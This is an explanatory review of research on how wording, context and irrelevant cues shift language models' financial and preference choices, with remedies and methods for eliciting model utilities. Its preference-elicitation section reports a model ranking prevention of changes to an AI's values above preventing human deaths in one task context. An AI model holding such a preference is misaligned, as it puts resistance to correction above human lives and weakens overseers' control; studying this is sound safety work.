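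The instruction may have done worse partly because the template, like the one Bini and colleagues used, asks for the recommendation before the reasoning.

Consistent advice can be bad advice. Suppose the startup either earns the user $2,000 or loses the whole $8,000. With a 60% chance of success, the investment loses 0.4 × 8,000 − 0.6 × 2,000 = $2,000 on average, so answering "yes" under both wordings is consistent but wrong for most clients. If success would instead earn $16,000, the investment gains $6,400 on average. The prompt doesn't include enough information to tell which case is closer to the truth, so "uncertain" is arguably the best answer under both wordings.

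### When the model sees an irrelevant picture

Something in the conversation unrelated to the options can also change a choice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models choose between a bond and a stock after looking at a picture. The bond always paid $3, and the stock won or lost $10. The chance of winning was 75% for a good stock and 25% for a bad one. Each model played 100 blocks of six rounds. The type of stock stayed the same within a block, so the model could learn from the results.

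If p is the probability that the stock is good, its chance of winning is 0.25 + 0.5p and its expected value is 10p − 5. The stock therefore beats the bond only when p is above 80%. After k wins in n rounds, the correct value of p is

1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k)).

One win raises it from 50% to 75%, which is not enough, and two wins in a row raise it to 90%.

Before each choice, the model described the past events or memories that the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a successful marriage proposal to a defeated sports team, and the instructions said that they had no connection with the investment. Even so, the models bought the stock more often after happier pictures. Zheng ranks the pictures in ten groups and multiplies the change per step by ten to get an effect of 16.8 percentage points. Only nine steps separate the bottom group from the top, so 15 points is a better figure. Pictures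 about financial markets had the strongest effect, but pictures of sport and weather also had one.

The models stated nearly the same probabilities after happy and sad pictures. The stated probabilities averaged 49%, and the correct average was 50%. Zheng concludes that the pictures affect how a model turns its beliefs into a choice, not the beliefs themselves.

The order of the questions complicates this conclusion. The model chose directly after seeing the picture but gave its probability only after seeing how the stock performed. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on the probability too. The models may therefore be more easily influenced just after a picture, whatever the question.

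Whether the models choose "wrong", as the title claims, also depends on the standard for a right choice. If good and bad stocks are equally common, someone maximizing expected value would buy the stock in about 21% of rounds, while the models bought it in 46%. Someone who likes risk could reasonably buy more often. But no attitude to risk explains why a picture should affect the purchases, so that effect is more convincing evidence of a fault.

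Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. With invented financial news, the rates were 59% and 34%. The pictures had less influence on the GPT-5 models than on older ones.

The pictures resemble Salant and Rubinstein's example of a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. Like gain or loss wording, they leave the payoffs unchanged, so a model that changes its choice because of them violates description invariance. But they add irrelevant material instead of redescribing the outcomes, so they need a different remedy. Stating both probabilities would not help, because the picture would still be in the conversation. A firm would have to keep such material out of the context when the model decides, which is hard if the agent remembers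 a customer's earlier chats.

### What a user's time is worth

Agents that book appointments and order food also have to trade money against a user's comfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse offers for a user, who would be paid to wait longer, walk farther, go hungry or take an electric shock. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

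In the main waiting scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment and has no other plans that day. The table gives the estimated price of an hour's wait in euros.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese | English, user asks directly | English, model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.19 | Under 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | Over 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
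| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 | 4.41 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 | 2.49 | 3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 | 6.74 | 10.50 |

Translation raised the price in 16 of 18 cases. A price of €8 in English and more than €1,000 in Dutch can't be justified, even though a user's language could be a clue to where they live and what they earn. Cedro and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't follow the cost of living. Translation doesn't change the offer, so these differences are among the largest failures of description invariance in any money decision given to a model.

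The comparison is looser when the user asks directly, because the model is helping someone decide instead of deciding for them. A different answer could reflect that change in role rather than the wording. Naming the type of appointment also changes the facts, because an hour's delay may matter more for a doctor's appointment than for a haircut.

Some answers were poor however the choice was described. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Every model tended to refuse or undervalue money that came with no inconvenience in at least one scenario, sometimes turning down as much as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. If such an offer is taken at face value, refusing it is a dominated option, but the models often explained that the offer seemed suspicious. Asking them to reason first eliminated these refusals in DeepSeek and GPT-4o and reduced them in Llama, Mixtral and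 Claude.

The researchers did not repeat the translated prompts with reasoning, so we don't know whether reasoning would also bring the prices in different languages closer together. All six models came out by early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

### When the seller chooses the wording

In the cases so far, the wording came from a researcher or the user, but in a market it often comes from someone who profits from the answer. Mills warns that whoever controls the assistant people shop through may influence which products they see and how the assistant ranks them. According to Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’*, the FCA's report also says that agents could influence how choices are framed.

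Suppose a firm sells an investment for $1,000 that has a 60% chance of paying back $1,500 and otherwise pays nothing. The average payout is $900, so each buyer loses $100 on average. The firm can advertise "a 60% chance of $1,500, otherwise nothing" or "a 40% chance of nothing, otherwise $1,500". If a client's agent buys with probability g under the first wording and l under the second, the firm's choice of wording costs the client

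(g − l) × $100

on average. Zhang and colleagues' models said "yes" at least 8 points more often under gain wording. With a gap of that size, the cost would be $8 per client, or $800,000 for a firm that reaches 100,000 clients through similar agents. The real gap might be smaller, because this advertisement gives the amounts and a model can work out that the investment loses money. The favourable wording would benefit clients if the investment were a good one.

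Repetition can make a small gap much larger. Suppose an agent checks the market every morning, sees the same offer each time, and stops once it has bought. On any given day, it has a 4% chance of buying under the first wording and a 2% chance under the second, independent of its earlier answers. After 30 days, the chance that it has bought is 1 − 0.96³⁰ = 71% under the first wording and 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45% under the second, so the daily gap of 2 points has grown to 25. A researcher who tested the agent once under each wording would probably dismiss the daily gap as negligible.

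The client can defend against this by having software restate every offer in a standard form, with all the outcomes and probabilities, before the agent reads it. This wouldn't stop a seller from splitting one bad deal into two attractive offers, because each offer would be accurate on its own.

### What a written mandate can settle

A human adviser normally asks about a client's risk tolerance, how long they can leave the money invested, and what else they own. A written mandate can give an agent the same information. Without one, the agent has to rely on its own attitude to risk, which Buchanan and Foster found varies between models.

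A mandate should remove a framing effect if it ranks the available options, the agent knows all their outcomes and probabilities, and the agent applies the mandate to final outcomes. A vague mandate often doesn't rank the options. If the $8,000 investment from the earlier client's $20,000 savings has a 60% chance of doubling and a 40% chance of losing everything, the client ends up with either $28,000 or $12,000. The table shows the certain sum that each client would consider as good as making this investment, using two common utility functions for people who dislike risk.

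| Client | Total wealth | Investing is as good as having | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | $20,000 | $20,799 | Invest |
| Logarithmic utility | $20,000 | $19,951 | Keep the money |
| Logarithmic utility | $120,000 | $121,343 | Invest |

"Moderately cautious" could describe all three clients, so a model with only that instruction would still have to use its own judgment, which the wording could affect. The last two rows show why the mandate should include the client's total wealth. The horizon also matters, because a client who needs the money in six months shouldn't put it into a startup that may take years to pay out.

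Fixed rules leave less to interpretation. If the mandate allows no more than 10% of savings in one company, the $8,000 investment breaks the rule however anyone describes it, and a program can block the trade without using the model. The mandate should also specify what to do when two options are equally good, such as leaving the money where it is.

These experiments don't show whether models follow a full mandate consistently across gain and loss wordings, because none varied both the mandate and the frame. Zheng's study comes closest. In one version, the prompt instructed the models to use their stated probability as "the only input to the investment choice". Their choices still differed greatly from the ones those probabilities implied, but the instruction didn't include a cut-off. A model that bought whenever it put the probability of a good stock above 50% would have followed the instruction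 and still bought far too often by Zheng's standard, which requires 80%. A proper test would give the model the cut-off or the utility function and check whether the effect of the wording or the picture disappears.

The controls Robinhood describes mostly limit the damage from a bad choice. The agent trades from a separate account, so it can lose only what the customer puts there. But if the agent can't see the customer's other savings, it can't judge a trade by its effect on total wealth, as a full mandate would require. Robinhood doesn't guarantee that an agent's output is suitable for the customer and says it isn't responsible for losses from the agent's decisions. Roberts reports that it is unclear who would be legally liable.

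Requiring approval for each trade gives the customer a chance to catch a mistake, but the customer may be relying on the agent's description of the trade. In Zhang and colleagues' study, raters saw more risk in answers to prompts worded in terms of losses. The customer would depend less on the agent's description if the approval screen showed the possible final amounts and their probabilities, calculated independently of it.

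## Why do the choices shift, and what reduces the shift?

Software that calculates a trade's possible outcomes protects a customer regardless of what causes the framing effect, but making the model itself more consistent is harder without knowing the cause. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model imitates human choices in its training text | Choices shift in the human direction, even on unfamiliar problems |
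| The model remembers famous problems | Choices shift on published problems but hardly on new ones |
| Training on human approval makes the model follow the user's hints | Shifts appear or grow after that stage of training |
| The model fails to compute the combined outcome | Shifts disappear when the model does the calculation or receives the totals |
| The wording carries information | Shifts disappear when the model knows that the wording was arbitrary |
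| The options are nearly tied, so small cues decide | Shifts are largest near a tie and small when one option is clearly better |

### Imitation and memory

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily models copy human choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which trade one for one. In one version, the prompt added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Each sure amount was offered once in each currency. A model that only favored certainty would accept the sure amount in either currency, so the difference between the two answers measures copying rather than risk aversion.

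When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of runs followed the human preference, accepting the favoured currency but not the other, and lost nothing by doing so. When the sure amount was 5, following the human preference meant giving up half of the value, and 17.0% of runs still did so. No attitude to risk can justify that choice, because the lottery is worth 10 however it turns out, which makes the sure 5 a dominated option.

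The models might have assumed that people had a good reason to prefer Tenits. In a second study, the prompt instead reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every run GPT-4o interpreted the reported choices as a preference for Tenits themselves.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of research on loss aversion, then offered them coin tosses with a possible gain and a possible loss. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as equal gains. The figure was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's weighting shifted in the same direction, but only between 1.05 and 1.17. The prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close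 to asking them to imitate the reported results. In another of the studies, which gave no such instruction, a made-up experiment with 43 participants influenced the models about as much as one with 10,583.

These results show that models copy behaviour described in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases can also lead models trained on them to show those biases, but they did not vary the training data.

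The direction of framing effects gives mixed support to the imitation explanation. All six models in the card experiment gambled more when the choice was worded in terms of losses, as people do. But on Kraishan's management problems, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people.

Models' memory of famous problems can't explain most of the effect. Chandramouli and Gernand found that framing changed models' choices in stories about storms, wildfires and a reserve fund, as well as in the familiar disease outbreak problem. A model could still recognise the pattern, because all four stories use the same numbers. But Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios don't follow that pattern, and wording still affected the models' answers.

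### Does later training cause the shift?

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then *fine-tune* it, for example on instructions paired with good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) compared how much each stage influences a model's biases by swapping the instruction data of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The researchers trained each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

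This fits the idea that biases come from the training text, but models with the same pretraining also share an architecture and a size, which could explain the result instead. Fine-tuning can shift a bias in either direction. The original fine-tuning changed how much the models overvalue outcomes that are certain, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. It raised T5's score from 0.09 to 0.17 and lowered OLMo's from 0 to −0.13.

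Instruction data don't include human ratings, so the swap doesn't test whether training on human approval causes framing effects. Ge and colleagues came a little closer by comparing versions of Olmo 3 saved before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They saw no systematic change in the model's choices between lotteries. However, their loss problems changed the payoffs, so the comparison provides little evidence about equivalent wordings.

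*CogBias* attributes the tendency to pick the first option in a list partly to approval training. Three finished models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time on opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. The study did not compare any model before and after approval training, so approval training may not be a cause.

### Calculation, hints and near-ties

Reasoning before choosing appears to reduce the shift when a calculation can settle the choice. In two-by-two games, where the payoffs often favour one action, it removed most of the story's influence. But Payne found that reasoning made no systematic difference in his stories, where a correct calculation ends in a tie. A model's failure to add up the payoffs could therefore explain why its choice reverses on the gift problem, but not why its advice changes about an investment whose payoffs the prompt never states.

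When the payoffs don't determine which option is better, a model's choice may depend on hints about what the user wants. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) studied such hints by asking 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, such as two jars of jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat, with the buyer considering an upgrade or paying with a gift card. Others presented it as an errand, with the buyer making a routine replacement or paying from a checking account.

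Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat, on average more than twice as often. The effect was larger in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 3 4B. Letting Qwen 3 models reason first did not reduce the effect, and significantly increased it in two of the four models.

Sun and colleagues tested a theory of human choice in which people first sort a decision into a familiar category. Someone who sees jam as a luxury rather than a staple then pays more attention to quality and less to price. To check whether models work this way, the researchers varied the prices and the product descriptions separately. The treat version made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and hint. The models' choices shifted as people's do, but mostly not through the change in attention that the theory describes.

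Most of these hints tell the model something about the buyer, so the prompts aren't economically equivalent. Someone who wants a treat may well prefer the better jam, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring the user's preferences. The gift card is closer to changing only the description, because the buyer keeps any unspent balance in both versions. It had the smallest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 36%.

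The same inference could explain some of the changes in financial advice, since a user who mentions the chance of failure may sound worried. Researchers could test this by keeping the sentence the same but saying in one prompt that the user wrote it and in another that a computer picked the wording at random. If the model is treating the wording as a hint from the user, the effect should be smaller with the second prompt.

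Small cues matter most when the options are nearly tied. This is partly arithmetic, since the same change in a model's scores moves the probabilities further near a tie. But Sun and colleagues found that in seven open models, the scores also changed more near a tie. The currency experiment also suggests that cues matter more when options are close, since the models copied people less when copying was expensive.

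Near-ties can explain why a shift is large, but not why it goes in a particular direction. A tie also does not always produce a shift, because a model can break ties the same way every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol nearly did in Mikaelson and colleagues' test.

### Why does Gemini 2.5 Pro look stable in one study and not in another?

Ge and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Pro and other reasoning models insensitive to gain and loss framing, but Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini's advice changed with the wording in 32.6% of cases. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies gave the model different tasks.

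Ge and colleagues' loss problems changed the payoffs, so Gemini's high score shows that it followed expected value, but doesn't show that it ignored the wording. Gemini would probably also choose consistently across equivalent descriptions of those lotteries, but the study didn't test this.

The lotteries also have an answer that can be calculated, so the wording need not affect a model that chooses by expected value. Zhang and colleagues' prompts, such as the one about a friend's startup, gave no amounts, so the wording could affect the stakes Gemini inferred.

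The shift also depends on which answers are allowed. Gemini had to answer A or B in the lottery study, but could choose "yes", "no" or "uncertain" in the advice study. Only 0.2% of its answer pairs in the advice study (about 2 of 950) switched between "yes" and "no". Its risk rating rose by 0.14 points under loss wording, half the average for the seven models. But its stated confidence differed between wordings by 1.57 points on a five-point scale, more than twice the difference for any other model. The wording mostly affected whether Gemini committed to a recommendation, which a test with only two possible answers can't detect.

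A model's rate also varies between tests. In the smaller conversational test, Gemini's rate fell from 32.6% to 14.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 22.8% to 32.0%.

An experiment could separate these causes by asking the startup question in four versions, with or without the amounts and with or without "uncertain" as an answer. If Gemini relies on calculation, adding the amounts should make its advice consistent whichever answers are allowed. If the "uncertain" option is responsible, removing it should make the advice consistent even without the amounts.

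A model may answer inconsistently even when a question has a correct answer, because it may not be able to find that answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on such questions in law, medicine and finance. Models with moderate average accuracy could still have almost no consistency across framings and phrasings.

### What changes inside the model

Hwang and colleagues examined the internal workings of three small open models as they chose between options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. Their rewordings stressed a value, the timing of consequences or vivid details, and always favoured the option the model had originally rejected, so the results show the effect of wording designed to change the model's choice. The last column shows the results for the same rewordings after a treatment called VALIGN.

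| What the rewording stresses | Model | Answers changed | Changed by plain paraphrase | Changed with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Values | Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| Values | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 32.5% |
| Timing | Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Timing | Mistral-7B | 23.0% | 15.9% | 16.8% |
| Timing | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
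| Vividness | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| Vividness | Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| Vividness | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Hwang and colleagues converted the hidden state at every layer into scores for possible next words. They compared cases where the rewording had changed the answer with cases where it hadn't. The two groups looked alike until the last few layers, where the scores for the options diverged.

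Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing acts late in the process, but their evidence is weak. They chose the groups in a way that guaranteed a difference at the end, and early layers may also hold relevant information that can't yet be translated into words. The words that do appear are more informative. Rewordings about timing produced terms such as "immediate" and "instantly", so the models represented the urgency and not only the letter of an option.

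VALIGN uses these findings to make choices steadier. It doesn't train the model further, but changes the prompt and the hidden state while the model is answering. A standing instruction first tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it. At one layer, the method then changes the hidden state h to

h* = h + αw,

where w is a direction taken from the model's hidden state when it is asked about its values, and α sets the strength. Finally, it removes the parts of h* that lie along four directions, v₁ to v₄:

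h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vₖ) vₖ.

These are the main directions in which the hidden state moves when a rewording changes the timing or vividness of a text.

Hwang and colleagues built the last step of VALIGN from two of the three kinds of rewording they tested it on, timing and vividness. When they left this step out for Llama, the share of changed answers rose from 13.3% to 45.6% for timing and from 13.4% to 32.5% for vividness. For values, the third kind, the share fell slightly, from 12.8% to 11.9%. The step therefore helped only with the kinds of rewording it was built from. Without it, the rest of the method left Llama less consistent on timing than no treatment at all (45.6% of answers changed, against 30.2%), so VALIGN might also do harm on an unfamiliar kind of rewording. The researchers did not test it on gain and loss wordings of the same gamble.

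*CogBias* tried a simpler intervention on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and one discouraging it. They averaged the difference in hidden states between the two, then subtracted a multiple of that average from the model's hidden states as it answered. At the best settings, this lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. The benchmark covers biases such as anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and favouring the first option, but has no separate results for gain and loss framing.

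Directions learned from one family of biases worked almost as well on the others, but much of the benefit may come from disturbing the model in general. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones reduced it by only 1.6% more. The disturbance can also make the model worse at other tasks. Llama's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by less than a point, but Qwen's fell by 19 points with the settings for judgment biases.

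### Comparing the remedies

The next table groups the main remedies by where they act. The last column shows whether researchers tested each one on a kind of frame they hadn't used to design it, which is a harder test than new scenarios with the same kind of frame.

| Where it acts | Remedy | Result | Tested on an unseen kind of frame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | State both chances | Changed advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7% | No, only on new scenarios |
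| Instructions | Ignore positive or negative wording | Changed advice fell from 34.2% to 22.8% | No, only on new scenarios |
| Instructions | Judge objectively | Changed answers rose from 22–32% to 51–53% | Yes, a general instruction tried on three kinds |
| Instructions | Rely on values, as a standing instruction | Changed answers fell by 1 to 10 points | Yes, a general instruction tried on three kinds |
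| Hidden state and instructions | VALIGN | Changed answers fell by 4 to 15 points | Partly: the rewordings about values |
| Hidden state | Subtract a bias direction | Biased answers fell by 26–32% | Yes, but random directions did nearly as well |
| Further training | Train towards a chosen risk attitude | New choices came close to the target | No, the sentence format stayed the same |

Rewriting the input has the strongest result, but it works only for differences that the software can detect. A program can easily restate a probability, but it would have more trouble rewriting a vivid story in neutral terms or detecting that two offers belong together. *DeFrame* (2026) proposes a separate method for questions about fairness, where the wording can change how biased a model appears.

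Instructions give much less predictable results. In *CogBias*, prompts meant to reduce bias made models much less likely to favour an option because of its position, but slightly lowered their accuracy on judgment questions. Hwang and colleagues found that a general instruction about values worked more reliably as a standing instruction than when placed immediately before or after the question.

The poor result for "judge objectively" should be read with some caution. Two unrelated answers to an evenly balanced two-option question differ half of the time, so a rate of 51% to 53% looks more like unrelated answers than a response to framing. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shifted the models' answers to the original wording. If the comparison used answers given before the instruction was added, the instruction itself caused some of the changes.

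Asking a model to reason step by step also increased the number of changed answers in that study. Its dilemmas were between competing values, which no calculation can settle. Even for lotteries, asking for mathematics does not reliably help. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

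Answering related questions together may also help. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o respond to all the coin tosses at once, the reported human behaviour affected its answers only where the possible gain and loss were equal, which meant that copying people did not lower the expected value.

Further training is the least tested remedy. Buchanan and Foster tested their trained models in only one layout, and the advantage of models trained for mathematics was clearest when the prompt stated the probabilities. A stronger test would be to train a model on gain and loss versions of the same choices, then test it on split prices and two-stage lotteries. The training should also include problems with a clearly better option, because otherwise a model could become consistent by always answering "uncertain".

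## Can preferences be measured from choices that depend on the wording?

Some researchers infer what a model values from its choices or stated judgments, a method called *preference elicitation*. Safety researchers use it to check, for example, whether a model would put its own survival above a person's life. If equivalent wordings lead to different choices, researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

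### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and showed them to the models in pairs. For each pair, they asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually sent each prompt ten times.

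They then assumed that the value a model places on an outcome varies from answer to answer around a fixed average. If μ is the average and σ² the variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x in 76% of answers. A program searches for the μ and σ values that best match all the observed choices. Buchanan and Foster's method is similar, but it ties each portfolio's utility to its return and risk, whereas here every outcome has a utility of its own.

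The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

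This kind of coherence doesn't establish description invariance. A model could rank all outcomes consistently when the prompt describes them as gains, and just as consistently in a different order when it describes them as losses. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed with the language, the punctuation, the option labels and the wording of the question, or when the question followed a long software log, and found that they stayed highly correlated. But the changes in "framing" were rewordings such as "Which of these choices would you select?" for "Which option do you prefer?", and none of the checks redescribed a gain as a loss.

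Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide a preference, because a model that always answers A is scored as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always answering A, citing as evidence that averaging made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. However, a model with a weak preference and a stronger pull towards the letter A would also answer A in both orders.

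The best-known results are exchange rates between goods. For each good, the researchers fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and calculated how much of one good is worth as much as a given amount of another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such rates magnify small changes because they depend exponentially on the utilities. If a is 0.5, shifting one good's utility by 0.35 doubles or halves the rate, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3.

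### How stable are the fitted utilities?

Newer models also choose coherently in this format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. However, the study also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the utilities depend on what the model is doing when it chooses. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The table shows how many outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of these contexts. The last column shows how much the ratio of two outcomes' utilities varies across contexts. It gives the largest ratio divided by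 the smallest, for the median pair of outcomes.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Largest ratio ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means the orders are identical). Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt. Most of the changes were among similar outcomes, and some involved questions that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing the death of one person from a given world region for six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions in the video script and none in the other contexts.

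The ratios probably overstate the effect. The largest of five noisy estimates exceeds the smallest even if the true utility is the same, and a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. But noise doesn't explain the whole pattern. In a related test on rankings of countries, changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

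A Reddit post and a school essay are also different tasks, so these contexts don't describe the same choice. A model may be predicting what the user wants to publish, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. Still, their results show that utilities measured with a bare prompt may not apply when the model is doing a task.

Two other studies question whether one utility function is enough to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several underlying rankings predict models' choices better than one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single, stable utility measured in dollars could reproduce models' average numerical judgments, and concludes that the judgments are inconsistent with one another.

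### One gamble and two attitudes to risk

The gift problem shows how framing can distort a fitted utility. If the utility of ending up with 1,000 is 0 and the utility of 2,000 is 1, then choosing 1,500 for sure over an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 implies that u(1,500) is above ½, which is risk aversion. Choosing the gamble implies that u(1,500) is below ½, which is risk seeking. In every answer that Bini and colleagues collected, GPT-4 chose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. A researcher who pooled the two frames would find the sure option chosen half of the time, set u(1,500) at ½ and report that the model is risk neutral.

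Since the expected values are equal, a risk-neutral model could have answered this way. Varying the sure amount would show whether the model is risk-neutral. Suppose a model takes the sure option in the gain frame whenever it would end up with at least 1,400, but in the loss frame only when it would end up with at least 1,600. A risk-neutral model would switch at 1,500 in both frames, so risk neutrality can't explain these choices.

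The model may have no preference when the sure amount is between 1,400 and 1,600, like a person who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20. If so, raising the sure amount from 1,500 to 1,510 wouldn't settle its choice. Other cues, such as the order of the options, should also sway it, and it should often decline to choose if the prompt allows this.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models often decline to choose when they are allowed to. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Models gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The researchers ranked the values from these abstract comparisons and again from the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tests, the correlation between its two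 rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline in the abstract comparisons, which suggests that forced answers had added noise to that ranking. When models could decline in the dilemmas too, many gave so few decisive answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model may also answer "depends" because the question leaves out relevant facts, so the answer doesn't always mean that it has no preference.

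**The model has a preference and makes errors.** Random errors alone would affect both frames equally and produce no framing gap, so at least some errors must depend on the wording. For example, if the model overlooks the gift, stating the final totals should make it favor the same option in both frames.

The choices alone can't determine the underlying preference. The log-odds of choosing the sure option are v + g in the gain frame and v + l in the loss frame, where v is the preference and g and l are the distortions from each wording, so there are two measurements for three unknowns. Without information cards, GPT-4o-mini chose the sure option in 83% of Chandramouli and Gernand's gain-frame runs and 23% of their loss-frame runs. If g and l are equal and opposite, it would choose the sure option 55% of the time without distortion. That figure is 83% if only the loss wording distorts its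 choices, and 23% if only the gain wording does.

**The model has a preference only where the frames agree.** It prefers the gamble to any sure amount below 1,400 and prefers any sure amount above 1,600 to the gamble. Between those amounts, the researcher reports no ranking. If this is right, the rankings that both frames share should also hold in untested frames.

### Keeping only what the frames agree on

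Economists face the same problem when they judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame, which they call an "ancillary condition". They say that x is *unambiguously chosen over* y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options.

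The relation P\* can't contain a cycle. Suppose that x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, and that the person is offered all three options. They can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. They have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule ranks more pairs without overruling some of the person's choices.

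If every menu can appear in every frame and the choices within each frame maximise a utility function, the rule ranks x above y exactly when x has higher utility than y in every frame. A researcher could therefore fit one utility function per frame, as Trhlik and colleagues did per context, and keep only the rankings that hold in all of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this would leave no ranking between preventing a death and protecting an AI's values in at least six of the seven regions.

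"Never" is too strict for a model that samples its answers, because a single stray answer would undo a ranking. One solution is to rank x above y if the share choosing y stays below some threshold, such as 5%, in every frame and on every menu that includes both. With a 5% threshold, this rule still excludes cycles of 20 or fewer options. On a menu of all the options in a cycle, each would have a share below 5%, so there would have to be more than 20 of them for the shares to add up to 100%. This argument requires menus with more than two options, but Mazeika and colleagues offered only pairs.

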